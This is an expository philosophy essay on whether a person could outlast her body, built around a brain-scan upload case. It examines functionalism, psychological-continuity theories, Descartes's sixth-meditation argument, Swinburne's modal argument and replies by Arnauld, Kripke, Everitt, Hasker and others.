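# Functionalism, Psychological Continuity and the Cartesian Argument against Physicalism

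## The question and the ideas it depends on

The Cartesian argument against physicalism concerns what kind of thing a person is. In its classic form, from the *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes argued that he could exist without his body and so was not a physical thing. Physicalists hold that everything in the actual world is physical or is nothing over and above the physical, and they have answered Descartes in several ways. One reply is to grant much of what he assumed and argue, from functionalism about the mind and the psychological-continuity theory of personal identity, that a person might outlast her body even though physicalism is true.

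### The case of Anna

Functionalism and the psychological continuity theory both apply to an imaginary case. On Monday a machine scans Anna's brain and records its complete state. On Tuesday a fire destroys her body, including her brain. On Wednesday a computer runs a program that has her memories and character. It answers questions about her childhood as she would have, and it worries about the same things. The scan caused the program to match her in these ways.

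Only one computer runs the program, and it starts after Anna's body has gone, so two people never have an equal claim to be Anna. The recording leaves out the hours between the scan and the fire, but she loses no more than she would by forgetting an evening. It doesn't matter whether engineers could ever do any of this.

Philosophers have discussed similar cases for decades. Sydney Shoemaker imagined a brain-state transfer, in which a machine copies the total state of one brain into another and erases the original. Olson (2002), in *What does Functionalism Tell Us about Personal Identity?*, uses it to test what a person can survive. Pruss (2009), in *Identity theory of mind*, describes an even closer case, in which his own mind is transferred into a computer with some of his memories intact and his brain is totally destroyed. Pruss does not believe this could happen, but he thinks a physicalist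 should believe it, because she should accept that a computer can have a mind and because some version of the memory theory is her best account of personal identity.

Functionalism is the theory that a state is a pain, a belief or a desire because of its role, meaning its typical causes and effects, and not because of its material. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this by saying that mental states are more like mousetraps than diamonds. The state that fills the role in a given creature or machine is called the realiser. Pain could have one realiser in a human brain and a quite different one in an android.

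Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of causal links of memory, intention, belief and character between a person at one time and a person at another. According to the psychological-continuity theory (the "memory theory", for short), a person lasts as long as such a chain continues. Shoemaker and many others add a non-branching clause, which allows only one later person to be psychologically continuous with the earlier one.

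With these in hand, the line of thought runs as follows.

1. If functionalism is true, the computer can have a mind, because the states of a running program can have the causes and effects that the states of Anna's brain had.
2. If the memory theory is true, that mind can be Anna's, because the scan links the memories and character present on Wednesday to those of Monday.
3. Anna's body no longer exists on Wednesday. So Anna can exist without her body.
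4. Descartes held that whoever can exist without her body is not a physical thing.
5. The physicalist accepts step 3 and denies that Anna is therefore something non-physical.

Steps 1 and 2 answer different questions. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, similarly divides the objections to uploading (transferring a mind to a computer) into those about the computer as a platform and those about personal identity. Someone could agree that a mind wakes up on Wednesday but insist that it belongs to a new person who wrongly believes she is Anna. Someone else could accept the memory theory but doubt that a computer ever remembers anything. Step 3 needs both theories, and philosophers disagree about how they are related. Shoemaker argues that functionalism entails a psychological-continuity theory, while Olson concludes that functionalism tells us little if anything about personal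 identity.

In step 5, the physicalist declines to draw Descartes's conclusion, and so has to explain how Anna could be wholly physical on Monday and still be able to exist without the body she had then. What counts as a good explanation depends on how we understand several terms that the five steps use loosely.

### Physicalism and the two dualisms

Many writers call physicalism "materialism", and the two words now usually name the same view. The phrase "nothing over and above" allows for things that no physicist would list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) gives the example of a United States appeals court. The court does not seem to be identical with any physical object, but physicalists can accept that it exists. They hold that all the physical facts together determine the facts about the court.

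Philosophers call this kind of dependence supervenience. One set of facts supervenes on another when the first cannot differ unless the second does. David Lewis illustrated it with a picture made entirely of dots. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but two pictures with the same dots in the same places cannot differ in symmetry or clutter. If physicalism is true, the facts about Anna's mind depend on the physical facts as the picture's clutter depends on its dots. Most philosophers who have considered the matter think physicalism requires more than supervenience. A dualist could hold that mind and matter are wholly distinct but necessarily connected. The mental facts would then supervene on the physical ones, but physicalism would still be false.

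Dualism comes in two main forms. Substance dualism is the view that a person is, or has as a part, a non-physical thing called a soul. On Plato's version, Anna is identical to her soul and is related to her body as a pilot is to a ship (Zimmerman 2005, *Dualism in the Philosophy of Mind*). On Richard Swinburne's version, she is made up of a soul and a body. Substance dualists also disagree about how unlike matter a soul is. Descartes thought that souls have no position in space and no parts. William Hasker, a contemporary dualist, places the soul in space and thinks that a sufficiently complex nervous system generates it.

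Property dualism is the view that mental properties are not physical properties, even if the thing that has them is physical. A property dualist can agree that Anna on Monday morning is a living animal with no non-physical part, but holds that her headache is something more than any physical feature of that animal. This claim is stronger than the claim that "headache" is not a word of fundamental physics. "Gale force" is not a word of fundamental physics either, yet nobody thinks that being gale force is a non-physical property of the wind. A being that could list every arrangement of particles in which a wind reaches gale force would have captured what all gales have in common. On Zimmerman's account, property dualists think that for at least some mental states, no such list, however long, would capture what all instances of the state have in common.

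Philosophers usually treat property dualism, like substance dualism, as inconsistent with physicalism, so the physicalist has to rule out both. If she shows that Anna has no soul, she has answered the substance dualist, but she still has to show that Anna's headache is physical.

Both physicalism and dualism have substantial support among professional philosophers. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003) reports a 2020 survey in which 51 percent accepted or leaned towards physicalism about consciousness and 22 percent accepted or leaned towards dualism.

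### Identity and possibility

Step 2 is a claim of numerical identity, the relation of being one and the same thing. Two copies of this morning's newspaper may be exactly alike, but they are still two things. The morning star and the evening star are one thing, the planet Venus, under two names. When philosophers ask whether Anna survives, they are asking whether the woman who lay in the scanner and the person who answers questions on Wednesday are one person or two. The case stipulates that they are alike, and philosophers disagree about whether this kind of likeness, with this kind of cause, is enough for them to be one person.

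Ordinary speech makes the point easy to miss. After a head injury or a religious conversion, Anna's friends might say that she had become a different person. They would mean that she had changed a great deal, which she could do only if she still existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* lists this confusion among the common misunderstandings.

Numerical identity also requires sharing every property, so if Anna is identical with her body, whatever is true of one is true of the other. Arguments like Descartes's rely on this rule. If Anna could survive the fire and her body could not, something seems to be true of her that is not true of her body.

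The word "can" in step 3 also needs explaining. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been, and the actual world is the way they are. Something is possible if it is true in at least one possible world, and necessary if it is true in all of them. There is a possible world in which Anna became a pilot, but none in which she is taller than herself. Step 3 concerns broadly logical, or metaphysical, possibility, the kind that Alvin Plantinga specifies at the start of *Against Materialism* (2006). It includes more than what is technically feasible, so the argument does not require anyone to build the scanner. On the usual view, it also includes more than the laws of nature allow, since those laws could have been different.

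Physicalism, by contrast, is a thesis only about the actual world. A physicalist can deny that there are souls without claiming that souls are impossible, just as a zoologist can report that there are no green swans without claiming that there could not have been any. Goff's definition of physicalism in *The Cartesian argument against physicalism* covers only actual concrete reality. David Chalmers, another critic of physicalism, allows in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism* that physicalism about our world is compatible with dualism being true in other worlds.

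The Cartesian argument, however, is about a particular person, not souls in general. A physicalist can accept that some possible world contains a thinking soul. That leaves open whether Anna, whom the physicalist takes to be physical in the actual world, could have been that soul or could have turned into it.

### Three senses of "without a body"

The phrase "without her body" in step 3 can mean at least three things, and small changes to what happens on Wednesday separate them.

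In the case as told, Anna's body is ash, but the computer is a physical object. If Anna is there, she has survived in another physical system. We can call this *non-biological survival*. Someone who believes in it need not believe in anything non-physical. They could even say that Anna has a body on Wednesday, a new one of metal and silicon, and has lost only the old one.

Suppose instead that on Wednesday the pattern in the recording is reproduced not in a computer but in ectoplasm, the ghostly stuff of Victorian séances that philosophers often use as an example of a non-physical material. One state of the ectoplasm leads to another just as one state of Anna's brain used to lead to another. The mental roles are still realised, but by states of something that is not physical. This is *non-physical realisation*, and functionalists accept that it is possible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of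 Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) explains, describing a state purely by its causes and effects puts no logical restriction on what sort of thing satisfies the description. Functionalism is therefore officially neutral between physicalism and dualism, although most functionalists are physicalists who think it overwhelmingly likely that only physical states in fact fill the roles.

In the final case, there is no ectoplasm either. There is a headache and a thought about what day it is, but they do not consist in states of a brain, a circuit or a ghostly stuff. This is an *unrealised mind*, meaning thought or experience that nothing more basic realises. Goff calls such a being a "pure and lonely thinker". In his version it is also alone in its world and exists only in the present moment, but the missing realiser is what distinguishes it from a mind made of ectoplasm. He maintains that attentive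 readers of Descartes's second meditation end up conceiving of exactly such a thinker, once they have doubted everything physical and found that they cannot doubt their own thinking. He also suspects that functionalists have felt safe from Descartes because they had ectoplasm in mind, which their theory can accommodate, and did not notice that the meditation had led them to conceive of an unrealised mind instead.

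Much of the dispute depends on which of these senses is meant. The computer on Wednesday is a case of non-biological survival, and a physicalist who accepts it has so far agreed only that Anna could swap one physical basis for another. Descartes's premise is that a person could exist without anything physical at all. Modern defenders of his argument tend to make this explicit. Zimmerman asks whether a person could survive the destruction of her entire body *without acquiring new bodily parts*, and a computer that keeps Anna going might well count as a new bodily part. A physicalist may accept the computer, hesitate over the ectoplasm and reject the unrealised mind as incoherent. If the sentence "Anna can exist without her body" is used for all three, her critics will think she has conceded the whole of Descartes's premise, and she may think she has answered an argument that she has not yet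 addressed.

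## The Cartesian argument from existing without a body

Descartes held that he could exist even if nothing physical did, and he argued for this in two stages. In the Second Meditation he doubts everything physical and finds that even a powerful deceiver could not mislead him about his own existence as a thinking thing. But as Goff points out, Descartes admits at this stage that the bodies he is supposing not to exist may be identical with the "I" of which he is aware. He does not argue that they are distinct until the Sixth Meditation, after he has satisfied himself that God exists.

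Readers often credit Descartes with a shorter argument, that I can doubt that my body exists but cannot doubt that I exist, so I am not my body. Yablo, in *The Real Distinction Between Mind and Body*, finds traces of it in Descartes's dialogue *The Search After Truth*. The argument is fallacious because what someone can doubt about a thing depends partly on how she is thinking of it. An ancient astronomer looking straight at the morning star might have doubted whether the evening star still existed, but she would have been wrong to infer that they were two things. The argument of the sixth meditation avoids this mistake because it depends on what is possible rather than on what someone can doubt.

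### The argument of the sixth meditation

The argument takes up part of one paragraph of the *Meditations on First Philosophy*. In Goff's layout, it runs roughly like this:

1. Anything I can clearly and distinctly conceive of is possible.
2. I can clearly and distinctly conceive of my mind and my body existing apart from each other.
3. So my mind and my body could exist apart.
4. If they could exist apart, they are distinct things.
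5. So my mind and my body are distinct things.

Descartes argues that whatever he clearly and distinctly conceives is possible, because God can produce it exactly as he conceives it. But he adds that it does not matter what power would separate the two things. God's role here is to mark what is possible, so an atheist can follow the argument by reading "God could bring it about" as "it is possible". Descartes says he judged something impossible for God only when he found a contradiction in trying to conceive it properly.

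Descartes distinguishes conceiving of something from picturing it. He understands what a figure with a thousand sides is, even though he cannot picture one, or at least his picture of it would be no different from his picture of one with ten thousand. So it is no objection to him that nobody can picture a mind without a body. He claims to understand himself as a thing that thinks and takes up no space, and body as a thing that takes up space and does not think. From these two ideas he concludes that he is "entirely and truly distinct from my body, and may exist without it".

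Descartes thought that mind and body are distinct but closely joined. A few paragraphs later he denies that he is in his body merely as a pilot is in a ship. A pilot sees damage to the hull, whereas Descartes feels pain when something injures his body, and he takes this as a sign of their close connection.

### The necessity of identity

If two things could exist apart, they are distinct now. This follows from a short proof that if things are identical, they are necessarily identical.

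1. Everything is necessarily identical with itself. So a is necessarily identical with a.
2. Suppose that a is b.
3. Then whatever is true of a is true of b, since they are one thing.
4. It is true of a that it is necessarily identical with a.
5. So it is true of b that it is necessarily identical with a.

So if a is b, there is no possible world in which a exists and is not b. It follows that if a could have existed without being b, a is not b. Suppose some possible world contains Anna but not her body. In that world she is not her body. By the proof, she is not her body in the actual world either, even if the two are together from her birth to her death.

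Logicians knew the proof before the early 1970s, when Saul Kripke explained which statements it covers. Materialists of the previous generation, such as J. J. C. Smart and David Armstrong, had said that the identity of mental events with physical events was a contingent fact, which science discovers and which might have been otherwise. If identity could be contingent in this way, a materialist about persons could accept that Anna might have existed without her body and still say that she is her body. Kripke ruled out this reply. He called names such as "Hesperus" (the evening star) and "Phosphorus" (the morning star) rigid designators, meaning that each picks out the same object in every possible world where it picks out anything. "The head of state" is not rigid, because it picks out different people in different possible worlds. Since "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both rigidly pick out Venus,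 Hesperus could not have failed to be Phosphorus, although it took astronomy to discover that they are identical.

Kripke's work supports Descartes's step from possible separation to distinctness, but it raises a problem for the step from conceiving to possibility. As Swinburne (2009) explains in *Substance Dualism*, the early Greeks could say "Hesperus is not Phosphorus" without contradicting themselves, and they could not have discovered just by thinking about the sentence that it could not be true. So a description may be free of contradiction and still describe something impossible. If "I exist without my body" is such a description, Descartes's test for possibility gives the wrong answer.

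### Swinburne's version

Richard Swinburne published a more formal argument in the 1980s and has defended it ever since. His version also aims at a stronger conclusion, that a person has an immaterial part. He set it in 1984 and left it there, though any year will do in which the person is conscious. Swinburne (1996), in *Dualism Intact*, uses four propositions:

- p: I am a conscious person and I exist in 1984.
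- q: At the very end of 1984, my body ceases to exist.
- r: During 1984, I have a soul.
- s: I still exist in 1985.

He also uses a variable, x, which stands for any consistent proposition that describes how things are in 1984 and is compatible with p and q together. Writing ◇ for "it is logically possible that" and ¬ for "not", the premises are:

- Premise 1: p
- Premise 2: for every x, ◇(p & q & x & s)
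- Premise 3: ¬◇(p & q & ¬r & s)

Premise 2 is that I could survive the loss of my body whatever else was the case in 1984. Premise 3 is that I could not survive it unless I already had a soul. The conclusion follows in five steps.

1. Suppose that ¬r ("I have no soul in 1984") were one of the propositions that x stands for. Then by premise 2 it would be possible for p, q, ¬r and s all to be true.
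2. Premise 3 rules that combination out. So ¬r is not one of the propositions that x stands for.
3. But ¬r does describe how things are in 1984. It can fail to qualify only because it is incompatible with p and q. So p and q together entail r.
4. All that q adds is what happens to my body at the end of the year, and that can hardly affect whether being a conscious person in 1984 entails having a soul in 1984. So p alone entails r.
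5. By premise 1, p is true. So r is true, and I have a soul in 1984.

The fourth step makes the result very strong. If p entails r, then every conscious person in every possible world has a soul, and a world of purely physical people is as impossible as a world of married bachelors.

Swinburne later had to restrict x to what he calls hard facts about 1984. Otherwise, "This is the last year of my life" might count as a fact about 1984, which would make premise 2 false. Swinburne (1996) explains in *Reply to Stump and Kretzmann* that a fact about one period is not hard in his sense if it entails a hard fact about another period.

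Swinburne supports premise 3 with the *quasi-Aristotelian assumption* that a thing continues to exist only if it goes on being made, at least in part, of some of the same stuff. If the desk in the study this afternoon is the desk that was there this morning, some part of it must be the same. He allows that an oak may replace all the atoms of the sapling it grew from, so long as it does so gradually. But in his thought experiment I lose my whole body in an instant, so gradual replacement is impossible. The assumption is "quasi" Aristotelian because Aristotle's stuff was ordinary matter, while Swinburne leaves room for stuff of another kind. If I lose all my ordinary matter at once and still exist, I must have kept some other stuff, which he calls my soul.

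A defender of the memory theory will reject premise 3, because she thinks a person can continue to exist even if none of the stuff she is made of does, and the computer on Wednesday contains none of Anna's. Swinburne agrees that the assumption is more open to doubt than the rest of his argument. He defends it because he thinks that people and desks should persist through time in broadly the same way, and that rival theories cannot properly handle cases in which two later people have an equal claim to be the original. Most of his critics, however, have attacked premise 2, which plays the same role as Descartes's claim that mind and body could exist apart.

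### Is a bodiless person conceivable?

Swinburne supports premise 2 with a story about a man who finds that he knows where the objects in a room are and can move them at will, as we do with our own limbs, but without using any particular chunk of matter to do so. Everitt (2000), in *Substance Dualism and Disembodied Existence*, doubts that the story makes sense once we ask for details. We see depth because we have two eyes set apart, and we see what is in front of us because our eyes face forwards. If the man has no eyes, it is unclear what determines which way he is looking. We can feel that a block of wood is rough on top and smooth underneath because our hands take up space and can touch both surfaces at once, but a man who takes up no space has nothing to touch them with.

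These questions about perceiving without a body are hard, but as Everitt acknowledges, the argument requires only that the man goes on existing, which he could do while thinking about arithmetic and perceiving nothing. Yablo mentions a more threatening group of arguments, associated with Kant, Wittgenstein and others, meant to show that the idea of a mind with nothing outside it contains a hidden contradiction. On one such view, what a person thinks about depends partly on her surroundings, so someone with no surroundings could not think about anything much. If any of these arguments succeeds, nobody has coherently conceived of what Descartes described. But they are all controversial, and the better-known objections concern what follows if we grant that he did conceive of it.

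The theologian Antoine Arnauld wrote the classic objection in 1640, and it appears with the reply in Descartes, *Objections III and IV, and Replies*. Suppose a man knows that the angle in a semicircle is a right angle, and so knows that a certain triangle drawn on the diameter is right-angled. He has not learned Pythagoras's theorem, and some fallacy has led him to deny it. Reasoning as Descartes does, he finds that he can clearly and distinctly understand that the triangle is right-angled while denying that the squares on its two shorter sides add up to the square on the longest. He concludes that this property is not part of the triangle's essence, and that God could make a right-angled triangle without it. He is wrong, because the theorem holds of every such triangle. Arnauld asks how Descartes knows that he is not making the same mistake. Perhaps taking up space belongs to his nature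 too, and he has not seen the connection.

Arnauld also noticed that the two halves of Descartes's premise are not equally important. It is easy to understand what a body is without thinking of minds, but this does not show that minds are not bodies, since people who believe that minds are bodies do not believe that every body is a mind. It is harder to understand a mind fully while leaving body out. Arnauld suspected that Descartes had merely abstracted the mind from the body, as geometers think of a line as length without breadth although nothing in the world has length and no breadth.

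Arnauld wanted Descartes to show that his knowledge of himself was "adequate", which Yablo takes to mean that it covers at least all his essential properties. Descartes answered that he needed only to conceive of himself as a complete thing, meaning something that could exist with just the features he was conceiving it to have. He conceded that there might be much in him that he was unaware of. He also distinguished ignoring a feature from denying it. A geometer can ignore a line's breadth, but once he thinks of length and breadth together, he cannot deny that the line has both. But Descartes maintained that he could think of mind and body together and still deny each of the other.

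The man with the triangle would say the same about Pythagoras's theorem, so this reply cannot be the whole answer. Goff's more useful point is that a proof can correct the man's mistake, because the theorem follows from what he already knows. Nobody expects a similar proof linking pain to the firing of particular nerve fibres. If there were one, neuroscientists could make their discoveries by reasoning alone. A provable link between pain and its causal role is more plausible, and some functionalists think there is one, but Goff finds it hard to believe that we could fail to notice such a basic part of what we mean by "pain".

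Yablo objects instead that Arnauld's doubt would apply to far too much. I am sure that I could have been born a day later than I was, because I can conceive of it without difficulty. If I could rely on such conceptions only after making sure that I knew all my essential properties, I could not rely on this one, and for all I knew my date of birth would be as essential to me as being a person. Arnauld himself did not follow this rule in his later correspondence with Leibniz. Leibniz told him that everything that ever happens to a person belongs to that person's essence. Arnauld objected that he might or might not take a certain journey and would be himself either way, and that he knew this by consulting his concept of himself.

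So it seems right to treat our conceiving of something as evidence that it is possible, until someone gives a reason to distrust that evidence. The mere chance that we have overlooked something is not such a reason, but since Kripke, critics of Descartes have been able to offer a better one.

### Water without H2O

Some things are conceivable but impossible. We can conceive of chemists announcing that water is not H2O, but water is H2O and, given that it is, could not have been anything else. Goff thinks this example does not refute Descartes, though he recalls learning as a first-year student that it does. Descartes's principle covers only clear and distinct conceiving, which must at least involve understanding what one is conceiving of.

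Goff imagines knowing negative charge only as the thing that his friend Dave, a physicist, was talking about the other night. Someone who knows only this can coherently suppose that negative charge enables a wizard to teleport. We learn nothing from this about what negative charge can do, because that person has no idea what it is. Goff calls a concept *opaque* if it reveals little or nothing about the nature of what it picks out, and *transparent* if it reveals the whole of that nature. The everyday concept of water is opaque, since a person can have it without knowing any chemistry. If clear and distinct conceiving uses only transparent concepts, the water example is not a counterexample to Descartes's principle, and Goff knows of no uncontroversial one.

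This preserves the link between conceiving and possibility, but Descartes must now show that his concept of himself is transparent. Thinking of oneself as "I" may be more like the ordinary way of thinking about water, which reliably picks something out but leaves its nature to be discovered later.

### What an actual person could undergo

The same issue lies beneath a dispute that looks at first like a technical point of logic. Alston and Smythe, in *Swinburne's Argument for Dualism* (1994), are happy to grant that a person could survive without a body. They argue that Swinburne has confused two claims:

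- It is impossible that I am only a body and also go on existing without one.
- If I am only a body, it is impossible for me to go on existing without one.

No one can be a bachelor and married at the same time, but it does not follow that a bachelor could not have been married instead. Similarly, even if I am in fact only a body, there may be another possible world in which I am partly a soul and might outlive my body. The fact that I could survive without a body would then show nothing about what I am made of in the actual world.

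Alston and Smythe find the same error behind premise 2. It is plausible that, whatever is true of me in 1984, I *could* exist in 1985 without my body, but premise 2 makes the stronger claim that my existing in 1985 without my body is possible *together with* whatever is true of me in 1984. They suggest replacing x with "I am purely material in 1984". They accept premise 3, which implies that a purely material person cannot outlast his body, so the substitution makes premise 2 false. Swinburne could disallow the substitution only by assuming that no conscious person is purely material, which is what he set out to prove. Urbaniak, in *Different Arguments, Same Problems*, finds the same kind of error in an old argument for fatalism and in the Church-Fitch paradox, a puzzle about whether every truth could be known.

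Swinburne replies that he always meant the stronger claim. He suggests that whatever we suppose about a conscious person's body in 1984, other people's bodies, or the proportion of nitrogen in the surface of Jupiter, it is still conceivable that the person goes on existing. He asks readers to set aside philosophical theses about the very point at issue, such as "I am purely material", and consult their sense of what is possible. He also rejects the comparison with bachelors because, on the quasi-Aristotelian assumption, the stuff a man is made of helps make him the particular man he is, whereas being unmarried does not. He quotes Kripke's example of a wooden lectern, which could not have been made from the start out of ice from the Thames. The same reasoning suggests that if I am made only of matter, I could not have been partly a soul.

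The lectern example answers the comparison with bachelors, but it weakens premise 2. The words "this lectern is made of ice" contain no contradiction, and we know that the lectern could not have been made of ice only because we know that it is made of wood. If people are like lecterns in this respect, finding no contradiction in the idea of my continuing to exist without a body does not show that I could, because whether I could depends on what I am made of. Alston and Smythe saw part of this. They concede that their objection would fail if purely material things were essentially material, but they point out that Swinburne could not say that such things are essentially material without revising his whole account of possibility, which he explains as the absence of contradiction. According to Moreland (2022), in *The modal argument and Bailey's contingent physicalism*, whether wholly physical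 things must be physical has recently become a focus of debate about arguments of this kind.

Shoemaker had already stated the doubt in general form in 1984, in a book he wrote with Swinburne. He thought it hopeless to infer what an actual thing could undergo from what we can coherently imagine. When I conceive of myself without a body, I learn that this is compatible with what I know about my nature. I can conceive of it just as easily if I am essentially material and do not know it.

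Swinburne agrees that thought experiments are not enough by themselves, and says that his argument also relies on the factual premise that I am a conscious person. We can use a thought experiment to work out what a certain *kind* of thing can undergo, but we need a factual premise to apply the result to a particular thing. For example, we can work out by reflection that no planet could survive losing all its matter at once, and we know from astronomy that Hesperus is a planet, so Hesperus could not survive this either. If Hesperus had turned out to be a ghost, that conclusion would not have followed.

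This is a fair account of how such reasoning works, but it depends on whether "conscious person" is the right sort of kind. It would have to describe what Anna is, as "planet" describes what Hesperus is. A physicalist may say that Anna is an animal and that "conscious" describes only what this animal does while its brain is working, just as "passenger" describes only what someone is doing. We cannot learn what a woman could survive from the fact that she is a passenger, and on this view the factual premise likewise leaves open what Anna could undergo.

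Swinburne needs a reason to think that when I refer to myself I know what kind of thing I am referring to, and he has since offered one. He calls a word an *informative designator* if anyone who knows how to use it thereby knows the essence of what it picks out. "Green" is an example, since there is no more to being green than what shows on the surface. "Water" was not one in the eighteenth century. He argues that "I", like "green", is an informative designator. I cannot notice a pain and wonder whether it is mine, though I can look at a planet and wonder whether it is Hesperus. He reasons that if I cannot misapply "I", what it refers to cannot have a hidden essence that ties me to a body.

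Hasker (2021), in *Swinburne's Are We Bodies or Souls?*, rejects this argument, although he is a dualist himself, because a sure way of picking something out need not reveal everything essential to it. In an example he borrows from Swinburne, a surgeon is about to put the two halves of Alexandra's brain into two different heads. She can conceive of waking up as one of the patients while the other is a stranger with false memories of her life. She can also conceive that her life will divide and that neither patient will strictly be her. At most one of these is possible for the kind of thing she is, and she can use "I" without difficulty and still not know which. Hasker suggests that we may know who we are without knowing what we are, and it is hard to see what in our use of "I" could show otherwise.

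### The charge of circularity

If we must know what we are made of before we can tell whether we could exist without a body, then the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. Everitt makes this objection using the example of a plastic chess set. Swinburne's reasoning would apply to the set as follows. There is no contradiction in saying that my chess set exists in a world without plastic, since a chess set can be made of wood. So my chess set must now have some part that is not plastic. This argument is obviously bad, and Everitt says the fault is that the phrase "my chess set" can be understood in two ways.

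If "my chess set" means whatever chess set I own, the premise is true, but nothing follows about the set on the table. If it means this very set, the conclusion follows, but nobody could know the premise is true without first finding out what the set is made of. "I" can only be read in the second way. Everitt concludes that Swinburne's argument is either invalid or question-begging, and that it seems sound because the two versions use the same words.

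Hasker had claimed in 1998, in a related charge, that no reasonably well-informed person would accept premise 2 unless she already accepted the conclusion. Swinburne (1998), in *The Modal Argument is Not Circular*, gives two replies. One is that premise 2 does not mention souls, so someone could accept it without even understanding the conclusion. He adds that the thought experiments behind it are simple enough for seven-year-olds who read fairy stories. Everitt answers that being able to follow a story is weak evidence that it could have happened, since children also follow stories about time travel, and a reader could enjoy a tale in which someone proves a self-contradictory mathematical claim.

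Swinburne's other, more interesting reply is that some philosophers accept premise 2 and reject premise 3. Some think, for example, that a traveller would survive teletransportation, in which a machine destroys his body and builds a replica elsewhere, but they don't think that he has a soul. So it is possible to accept premise 2 without accepting the conclusion. This limits the charge, but it also shows the difficulty with the argument. Someone who accepts premise 3 thinks that only a person with a soul could outlast her body, so it is hard to see why she would grant that every conscious person could do so unless she already thought that every conscious person had a soul. Someone who rejects premise 3 may well find premise 2 plausible, but the argument gives her no reason to believe in souls. Repairing the logic doesn't seem to help. *Swinburne's Modal Argument for the Existence of a Soul*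 offers a valid version with a weaker premise that escapes the "purely material" substitution, but this version is circular in Hasker's sense.

### What follows if the premises are granted

Goff, who thinks that Descartes's argument deserves far more respect than it usually gets, agrees that it fails to establish substance dualism. At the end of the second meditation I am thinking of myself by means of my thoughts and experiences. There may be more to me than those, including physical aspects that have no conceptual connection with anything mental, and no amount of reflection on my thoughts would reveal them. So Descartes cannot show that he has a clear and distinct conception of himself existing without his body. (On Goff's view, a revised argument about mental properties, with no claim about the thing that has them, does succeed.)

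Pierre Gassendi had made a similar complaint to Descartes. He granted that Descartes thinks, but wanted to know what sort of thing does the thinking. Saying that it doubts and understands, he objected, is like saying that wine is a sweet, intoxicating liquid pressed from grapes when someone has asked what wine is made of. Descartes replied that we know a substance by knowing its attributes, and that the more of them we know, the better we understand it. This reply works only if the attributes we know include all the essential ones.

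Someone might still grant the premises, perhaps because she thinks that the memory theory, rather than Descartes's act of conceiving, gives her a reason to believe that Anna could exist without her body. The premises imply, by the necessity of identity, that Anna is not her body, which contradicts the view that a person simply is a human body. But Yablo warns that results of this kind are easy to get. If Anna's body will still be there for a while after she dies an ordinary death, that is enough to show that she and her body are two things. By the same reasoning, a statue is not the lump of clay it is made from, since the clay existed before the statue and can outlast it, but no one concludes that the statue is made of something other than clay.

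Even if Anna could have existed without *this* body, she might still need some body or other, as a statue needs some lump of matter. Descartes believed the much stronger claim that he could exist as an unrealised mind. But as Yablo points out, even that claim, applied to Anna, is only about how she could have been. It is compatible with her body actually making her up entirely, so that on Monday morning she has the same size, shape and weight as her body.

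## What functionalism allows a mind to be made of

The physicalist's case that Anna could outlast her body begins with functionalism. Exactly how functionalism defines mental states determines what it allows a mind to be made of.

### Defining pain without mental words

Most functionalists now use a method that David Lewis developed in 1972 from an idea of Frank Ramsey's. It starts from a psychological theory, which can be very simple. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), uses a toy theory that comes to three sentences:

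- Skin damage causes pain.
- Pain causes worry and makes a person say "ouch".
- Worry makes a person wrinkle her brow.

The only mental words here are "pain" and "worry". Lewis's method removes them in three steps.

1. Replace each mental word with a variable, say F for "pain" and G for "worry", and join the sentences together: skin damage causes F, F causes G and "ouch", and G causes brow-wrinkling.
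2. Say that there are states that fit this pattern. With ∃ for "there is", the result is ∃F ∃G (skin damage causes F & F causes G & F causes "ouch" & G causes brow-wrinkling). This is the theory's Ramsey sentence.
3. Add that someone has the state that took the place of "pain". So x is in pain if and only if ∃F ∃G (skin damage causes F & F causes G & F causes "ouch" & G causes brow-wrinkling & x has F).

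A person is in pain if she is in a state that is caused by skin damage and that causes both her saying "ouch" and a second state, which wrinkles her brow. She is worried if she is in the second of two states related in this way. Pain and worry each help to define the other, but the definitions are not circular because neither contains the word "pain" or "worry".

Behaviourists tried to define each mental state separately, by what a person in that state is disposed to do. They failed because what people do also depends on their other mental states. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gene believes it will rain but takes no umbrella, because he enjoys getting wet. Lewis's method avoids the problem by defining all the states at once, through their effects on one another and on behaviour.

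The toy theory is too crude to be true. Block points out that an engineer could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a brow, a recorded "ouch" and two internal states that fit the pattern, and that the machine would feel nothing. Functionalists claim that some much richer theory would leave nothing out, so that being in pain is just being in the state it describes.

Even the richest theory will not define every mental state in this way. Suppose someone creates a cell-for-cell duplicate of a man who remembers his bar mitzvah. The duplicate has the same functional organisation, but it never had a bar mitzvah and so cannot remember one. Block concludes that functionalism can cover only "narrow" states, which depend on nothing outside the person at the time. So the program's organisation on Wednesday does not by itself determine whether the computer remembers Anna's childhood or only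 seems to. That also depends on how the apparent memories got there, which is a question for the memory theory.

### Which theory, and which state

Functionalists disagree about which theory the method should use. *Analytic* functionalists, including Lewis, David Armstrong and Sydney Shoemaker, use common sense. They take things everyone knows about pain to be part of what "pain" means. *Empirical* functionalists, including Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor, use the best scientific psychology, whatever it turns out to be.

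The analytic version appealed to physicalists partly because it answered an objection by Max Black. Early identity theorists had said that "pain" and "C-fibre firing" (the activity of certain nerve fibres) differ in meaning but name the same state. Black replied that two terms with different meanings can name one thing only by picking out different properties of it. The brain state would then need a distinctively mental property by which we recognise it as pain, which looks like property dualism. But if "pain" just means "the state with such-and-such causes and effects", the property is causal, and a physicalist can accept it.

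The choice of theory also affects how closely a computer must resemble Anna. Common-sense psychology includes no neuroscience, so systems that work very differently inside could all satisfy it. Scientific psychology may include much finer detail, such as how stress affects the decay of memories. A program that matched Anna only roughly might therefore feel pain according to the analytic functionalist but not the empirical one. Block thinks every version of functionalism is either too *liberal*, counting things without minds as having them, or too *chauvinist*, denying minds to things that have them.

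Functionalists also disagree about what pain is once we have the definition. Suppose C-fibre firing fills the pain role in human beings. *Role functionalists* say that pain is the higher-level property of being in some state or other that fills the role. *Realiser functionalists*, such as Armstrong and Lewis, say that pain is whatever state fills the role, so in human beings it is C-fibre firing. If the role is like the office of mayor, role functionalists identify pain with holding the office, and realiser functionalists identify it with the person who holds it.

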